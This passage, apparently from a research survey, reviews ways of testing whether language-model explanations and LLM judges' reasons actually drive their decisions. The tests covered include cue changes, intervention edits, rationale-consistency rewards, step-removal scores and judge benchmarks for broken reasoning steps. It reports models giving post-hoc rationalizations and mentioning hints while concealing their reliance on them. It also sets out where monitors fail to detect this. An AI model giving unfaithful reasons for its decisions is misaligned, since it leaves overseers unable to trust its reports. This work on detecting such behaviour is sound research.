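With this procedure, labels changed the average share of each outcome by less than one percentage point. Other irrelevant changes also had little effect. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts for that summary rose by 4 to 11 points under the plain instructions, 9 to 14 points under the four criteria, and at most 2 points with locked evidence.

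The procedure may be stable partly because it declares so many ties. A judge that always answered "tie" would be cue-invariant but useless for comparing summaries. Ties were the right answer for most of these pairs, but Tapwal and colleagues do not report how well the procedure separates summaries that clearly differ in quality.

Hong and colleagues tested a similar idea on texts that do differ in quality. Their system, RULERS, converts a rubric into a fixed checklist for every text in a task. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence. A program then checks the citations against the text, and a formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples turns the results into a score.

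Removing the evidence requirement reduced agreement with human scores on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. None of the drops clearly exceeds its margin of error. Requiring evidence therefore doesn't seem to hurt accuracy and may improve it, and it also gives an auditor something to check.

Locking stops the judge from rewriting its evidence after seeing the scores, but the judge can still choose evidence to suit a preference. A judge that already favours reply A can quote A's best sentences and B's worst, as a "predict-select-predict" system might. A program that checks whether the quotations are genuine would not detect this selection. In Tapwal and colleagues' prompts, the judge could also still see the summaries and their labels while scoring. A separate judge that sees only the notes would have to base its scores on them, though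 the notes could still be one-sided.

### The right verdict with different reasons

The tests so far look for something that should not affect the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a judge's reasons with those of human experts who judged the same responses. GPT-5 split each expert's written comments into separate, concrete points. The judge lists its reasons before giving a verdict, and another language model scores how well each reason matches each human point.

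If s(h, m) is the score from 0 to 1 for the match between human reason h and model reason m, rationale consistency is:

RC = average over examples of [ best total of s(h, m) / number of human reasons ]

The score is the highest total possible when the judge's reasons are paired with the human reasons and each reason is used at most once. This limit prevents a vague remark such as "B follows the instructions better" from earning credit for several human reasons. Every judge must give the same number of reasons, such as five.

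One prompt asked for advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a limit of 100. The experts preferred response B and gave four reasons:

| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A omits the product name, "Tips" | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Matched |
| B omits the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Matched |

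Both of OpenAI's models chose B. o3-mini's reasons included B's emoji and its heading, which said the advertisements were under 100 characters. The heading was accurate, but o3-mini accepted it without checking the length of either response. The kind of self-certification that appeared in models trained with Rubric-ARM could easily mislead a judge like this.

The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two models chose the correct response about equally often. The ranking of models barely depended on which language model did the matching. But a low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, because an expert's list may leave out good ones.

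They then trained judges with a reward that multiplies two parts:

Reward = R_reasons × R_verdict

R_verdict is 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_reasons is highest when the judge's list contains all the human reasons and puts them first. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third items match two of them, R_reasons is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. Wang and colleagues also trained the same models with R_verdict alone for comparison.

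| Rationale consistency | General, code and science tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Rewarding the model only for its verdict made its reasons less like the experts'. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picked a winner first and then praised it, which would be post-hoc rationalization. But the model could also have compared the responses internally and stopped writing the comparison down because the reward no longer depended on it.

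Adding the reward for reasons almost eliminated one-sided praise and produced more accurate verdicts than training on verdicts alone. Average accuracy on two judging benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These gains are consistent with the reasons helping the judge decide. But the training may instead have taught the model which faults to look for, and it might notice them whether or not it writes them down.

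A match between a judge's stated reasons and human reasons does not show that those reasons determined the verdict. o3 might have chosen B for its layout and then listed the faults that people usually mention. The experts may also have thought of the reasons in their comments after choosing.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for its reasons alone, it learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. Multiplying that reward by the reward for a correct verdict removes the incentive to get the verdict wrong, but it still gives full reward for a good list and a correct verdict when the two are unrelated. A more direct test would be to edit the list before the judge gives its verdict, for example by changing "A exceeds the limit" to "B exceeds the limit", and see whether the judge changes its choice.

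## What each test can and cannot tell apart

Tests for restatement often disagree about the same explanation because they answer different questions. The table compares six families of test.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | What causes a false alarm | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the answer from the explanation alone | Values or text that give the answer away | Invented reasons that would suit either answer | A valid proof or any other sound argument | The explanation and the answer |
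| Information beyond a reference | A label hidden in concept values, or a rationale that adds nothing to the bare answer | True and relevant facts picked to fit a settled answer | A reference that omits legitimate content, such as honest uncertainty | A trusted reference: annotated concepts, an empty rationale or human scores |
| Dating the decision | An answer that the system could give before explaining it | A bias that acts while the model is writing | A good first guess that the model goes on to check | Activations, or the ability to interrupt the model |
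| Intervention | An explanation that the answer does not depend on | An answer copied from a statement of it in the text | A repeated step, or an edit that the model notices and repairs | The ability to edit the explanation and rerun what follows |
| Cue change | An influence that the explanation leaves out | Any influence that nobody thought to test | Random variation between runs, or a cue that is real evidence | The ability to change the input and rerun the system |
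| Behaviour on changed inputs | An explanation that does not help a reader predict other decisions | Accurate reasons written too late to matter | A change that the explanation had no reason to cover | New inputs and a reader to make predictions |

No test can detect a fault that leaves everything it measures unchanged. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) puts this formally for judges that review the work of medical AI agents. Let τ₀ be the record of a correct run, τ a copy with a planted fault, and V the part of the record that the judge receives:

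If V(τ) = V(τ₀), then E[Δ] = 0

A judge that receives only the final answer can't detect a fault that leaves the answer the same, however capable the judge is. *trajectory-judge* (2026) includes a set of 50 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one in which the agent used the wrong tool. A judge given only the outcome flagged the faulty and clean runs equally often. A 14-billion-parameter judge that checked the steps flagged only the faulty run in all 50 pairs, but an 8-billion-parameter judge that also checked them did not distinguish the two runs, so access to the relevant evidence is not sufficient.

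*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for interventions. A test based only on how models respond to edits cannot distinguish a model that uses its reasoning from one that writes it as a by-product if both respond identically to every edit.

Combining requirements doesn't remove these gaps. *RFEval* (2026) inserts contrary reasoning into a model's output. It counts the model as faithful only if its reasoning and answer agree both with and without the insertion, and the insertion changes the position taken in the reasoning or the answer. A model that copies its answer from the line "The answer is True" in its reasoning could meet both requirements.

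### One decision explained in three ways

Suppose a hospital is testing three AI systems that recommend whether to admit patients with pneumonia. One patient is 70, has an oxygen saturation of 88% and lives alone.

- A concept bottleneck model outputs 0.9 for low oxygen, 0.1 for confusion and 0.8 for living alone, then predicts "admit".
- A language model writes that her oxygen is too low to treat at home, that she is not confused, and that nobody would notice if she got worse. It then recommends admission.
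- A judge scores two draft plans, one to admit her and one to send her home with antibiotics. The criteria are how well each plan deals with her oxygen level, mental state and support at home. A program adds up the scores, and the plan to admit her wins.

Each system admits half of 200 test patients. An auditor applies four checks to each system.

The excess check compares how well a reader can predict the decision from the explanation with how well they can predict it from a reference. For the concept model, the reference is clinicians' yes-or-no values. For the language model, it is notes on the same findings by a clinician who has not seen the recommendation. The auditor also deletes the closing recommendation from the language model's text. For the judge, the reference is clinicians' scores on each criterion.

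The early check obtains a decision before the explanation exists. The auditor probes an earlier layer of the concept model, forces an answer from the language model, and has the judge give an overall verdict before scoring anything.

For the edit check, the auditor selects 40 patients whose admission should depend on low oxygen, changes that finding or score in the explanation, and counts how many decisions reverse. For the tag check, the auditor randomly adds either "likely admission" or "likely discharge" to each record and counts how many decisions change. The results below are invented.

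| Check | Concept values | Written reasoning | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision predicted from the explanation | 94% | 90% | 100% |
| Decision predicted from the reference | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Early answer matches the final one | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Edit reverses the decision | 18 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Random tag changes the decision | 2% | 3% | 22% |

The concept values predict the decision 14 points better than the true values do, and correcting the oxygen value reverses fewer than half of the decisions. These results suggest that the concept values carry information about the decision beyond the three findings. The early check adds little here, because a layer that contains the evidence for the concepts will usually reveal the decision too.

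The early check and the edit check gave results for the written reasoning that seem contradictory but can both be right. The model could usually give its final recommendation before it wrote anything, yet changing the oxygen finding in the text usually reversed that recommendation. This can happen if the model uses the reasoning to check a good first guess. The auditor can examine the 14 of 200 patients (7%) whose recommendation changed during the reasoning. If clinicians agree with the new recommendation for 12 of them and the old one for two, the reasoning removed a net ten errors and raised accuracy across the 200 by five percentage points. If the split is seven and seven, the reasoning did not change accuracy.

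The rubric scores pass the edit check perfectly, but adding a meaningless tag changes 22% of the verdicts. Rerunning the judge without a tag changes only 2%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The scores were bound to pass the edit check because the program calculates the verdict from them, and the check doesn't show what the scores themselves depend on. If the tag moves the scores on all three criteria in the same direction, the scores restate a preference that came from the tag.

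### What a test needs in a new system

A concept leakage score needs true concept values as its reference, so it applies to rubric criteria only if each criterion has independent human scores. The raters must not know the judge's verdict, and ideally each rater scores only one criterion, since human scores can also show a halo effect.

Even then, the result is harder to interpret than in a concept model. The judge's scores always predict the verdict perfectly, so the 24-point excess in the hospital example also includes honest disagreement between the judge and the clinicians. If one group of clinicians' scores predicted another group's verdicts 84% of the time, such disagreement could account for 16 of the 24 points.

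An auditor can split written reasoning into claims and ask a clinician to confirm each one. But even if the clinician confirms every claim, the choice of claims can reveal the decision, as the choice of highlighted words did in earlier systems. The reference used for comparison must therefore also show which findings a clinician would have mentioned without knowing the decision.

Finding when a decision was made requires an explanation that the system produces over time, such as a chain of thought or the scores a judge writes one after another. This test doesn't work on a concept model, which computes all its concept values in a single pass. Intervention requires a component that takes the explanation as input and could respond to it in more than one way, so it reveals little about a program that adds up scores.

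Cue tests are the easiest to transfer because they need only an irrelevant cue and a rerun without it, but the size of the effect may not transfer. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only summaries and did not measure how much their results vary between runs with different random seeds.

Trained detectors of unfaithful reasoning transfer poorly to new subjects, models and languages. When Mohammad and colleagues tested existing detectors this way, every detector's AUC fell by at least 0.15. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 in a new language, which is no better than guessing. Over 80% of the instability in individual verdicts came from random seeds, although the researchers had expected most of it to come from changes of setting. Combining four runs of an ordinary detector gave almost the same stability as their more elaborate method. An auditor should therefore repeat a test several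 times before trusting its verdict on one explanation.

### Editing a model so that its reason is known

To check a test, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Hard-concept models provide a zero point for leakage scores, and planted rationales that only state the answer provide one for measures of added information. Tests of whether reasoning produced an answer are harder to check because nobody can observe the real reason directly.

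Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, got around this by changing what a model believes. They made one copy of a model treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for one copy and an unfaithful one for the other. A test's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

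D(F) = (1/n) Σ 1[ F(faithful) > F(unfaithful) ]

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three tasks. Guessing scores 0.5 if the test never produces ties. The last row shows CC-SHAP, a method that compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

| Test | Fact checking: Qwen | Fact checking: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-step questions: Qwen | Multi-step questions: Gemma |
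|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler text | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

The filler test was the best of these on fact checking with Qwen and the worst with Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, but it rarely did much better than guessing. No test was significantly better than guessing on multi-step questions, which most resemble the reasoning people want to audit.

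Simulatability, the improvement in a reader's predictions, scored at most 0.077. It has only a few possible values, so both explanations in a pair often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the test rated unfaithful explanations higher. Ties also affect the filler test, which on fact checking with Qwen scored 0.824 when it measured changes in probability, but 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed.

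The method relies on the edits working. In a fourth task, on analogies, the supposedly faithful explanation was more plausible under the edited models in fewer than half of cases, so that task's labels are doubtful. Most of the explanations were written to fit the edits rather than generated by the models themselves.

Training can also give a model a known basis for its decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the attributes of different options. Their reported weights correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Such models could show whether a test ranks reports by accuracy, which is harder than separating true from false. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* trained models on arithmetic problems, some of which contained numbers that provided a shortcut to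 the answer. The models skipped their written steps more often when the shortcut was available, so a sound test should find a difference between those problems and the rest.

### Expert labels and a score that points the wrong way

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps or reasons that covered only the chosen option. They agreed closely, but they could both still be wrong about what produced the text.

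Of eleven methods, language models that read the whole chain usually matched the labels best. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the best judge had an F1 score of 77.7, compared with 47.9 for inserted mistakes and 35.4 for guessing. But on biology questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, all five tests that altered the reasoning or the options did better than that judge. The judges may have an advantage because they read the same visible signs as the experts.

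Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used these labels to audit a step-removal score. For a chain of T steps with the answer a, the score is:

S = (1/T) Σᵢ | P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i) |

A high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, but the score's AUC against the experts' labels was 0.349, significantly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Among correct answers, chains labelled faithful averaged 0.230, while post-hoc chains averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a deleted step again, whereas a rationalization may be coherent only as a whole.

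The experts' labels are also closely tied to whether the answer was right. In the version of the dataset analysed, 69% of the unfaithful chains led to wrong answers. An earlier version put that share at about 52%, so the exact figure is unreliable. The experts could probably tell which answers were wrong, which may have influenced their labels. Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.696, better than any of the automatic scores. A GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.782 overall, with 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. None of the automatic scores detectably beat guessing on wrong answers.

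Planted cases may not resemble natural rationalization. Angdembay and colleagues told models to justify a given answer, then trained probes to recognise the resulting text. The probes recognised it in all seven models tested, but those checked against the experts' labels did not reliably identify unfaithful chains. Probes trained on answers that had changed after a hint did somewhat better for Llama, with an average AUC of 0.616 on wrong answers.

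Angdembay and colleagues counted an answer as hint-driven if Llama was wrong without the hint and right with it. When they asked those questions again without the hint, Llama answered 59% of them correctly, so many of the apparent hint effects could have been chance.

### Can model judges find broken or missing steps?

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested judges on faults at known positions. It used 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step correct. In one version of each solution, a language model replaced a middle step with a plausible but inconsistent one, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". In other versions, Mittal and Arike deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps.

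| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a broken step, given the steps before it | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Flags the original sound step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Flags a full solution with a broken step | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Flags a full solution with no broken step | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Names the exact broken step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Completeness score after losing 70% of middle steps (0 to 4) | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

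False alarms matter as much as detections. If 50 of 1,000 solutions contained a broken step, o4-mini, at its rates for full solutions, would flag about 47 of them and about 384 of the 950 sound ones. Only 11% of its warnings would be right.

The judges also overestimated how complete the solutions were. After the largest deletion, all three gave average scores well above the reference score of 2.17. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1 with access to the missing steps, not from people, and a solution may remain clear without some of its steps. The reference is still useful for comparing rankings, and after the largest deletion the judges' scores correlated with it only weakly (0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1). This is a concern for detecting restatement, because a text that restates its answer is missing all the steps that should support it. C2-Faith did not test that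 case, and newer judges may do better.

A judge with perfect results on C2-Faith could still miss post-hoc rationalization. The benchmark tests whether each step follows and whether any steps are missing, but a model can write a complete, valid derivation after settling on its answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports that reward models often gave higher scores to reasoning written to fit a leaked answer than to genuine reasoning. Adding a signal based on how early the model became confident shifted the scores in favor of genuine reasoning.

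### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

Cue tests need a rule for deciding whether an explanation has disclosed the cue. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three rules to the same 10,276 chains of thought, in which twelve models had changed their answers to match a hint. A search for fixed phrases classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to review the remaining chains raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7% as faithful.

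The gap was largest for hints that appealed to the user's opinion or an authority, where the panel method counted 97.3% as faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. A model can mention such a hint without admitting to relying on it, for example by writing that a professor suggested C, then arguing for C as if the suggestion had played no part. The choice of rule also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet. Young does not treat any of the rules as correct and recommends reporting results from several.

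### When two tests agree for the wrong reason

If no ground truth is available, researchers may take agreement between two tests as evidence that both work. But the tests may agree because the same irrelevant factor affects both. Suppose that truncating the reasoning and deleting a step both change the answer more often when the model was uncertain to begin with. Let C be this initial uncertainty, and let each test's score be C plus independent noise e of equal variance:

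A = C + e₁ and B = C + e₂

corr(A, B) = Var(C) / [ Var(C) + Var(e) ]

If C varies four times as much as the noise, the correlation is 0.8, even though neither score contains any information about faithfulness.

Angdembay and colleagues found a signal that correlated with the step-removal score at 0.87 but predicted the experts' labels no better than guessing. A researcher who used the step-removal score as the standard would have considered that signal excellent.

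Agreement between two measures is even weaker evidence when they use the same data. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.67 between three measures of how much an edit changes the answer. Two of them, the change in probability and the change in its logarithm, ranked the model's outputs almost identically. This is good evidence that the conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale, but because all three measures use the same edits, it isn't evidence that the edits reveal faithfulness.

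A test can clearly separate two models and still rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) predicted which of two models would be more faithful from how often each disclosed influences on its answers, then tested several measures on them. The models' scores differed significantly on every measure, but one measure ranked the model predicted to be less faithful higher.

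Comparing chains with similar initial uncertainty, or only those with correct answers, removes some shared confounds. Combining tests that use different evidence also helps. On wrong answers by Llama, the GPT-4o-mini judge's scores and a probe's scores were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.05). The combined scores matched the experts' labels modestly better than the judge's scores alone, so each test had detected something the other missed.
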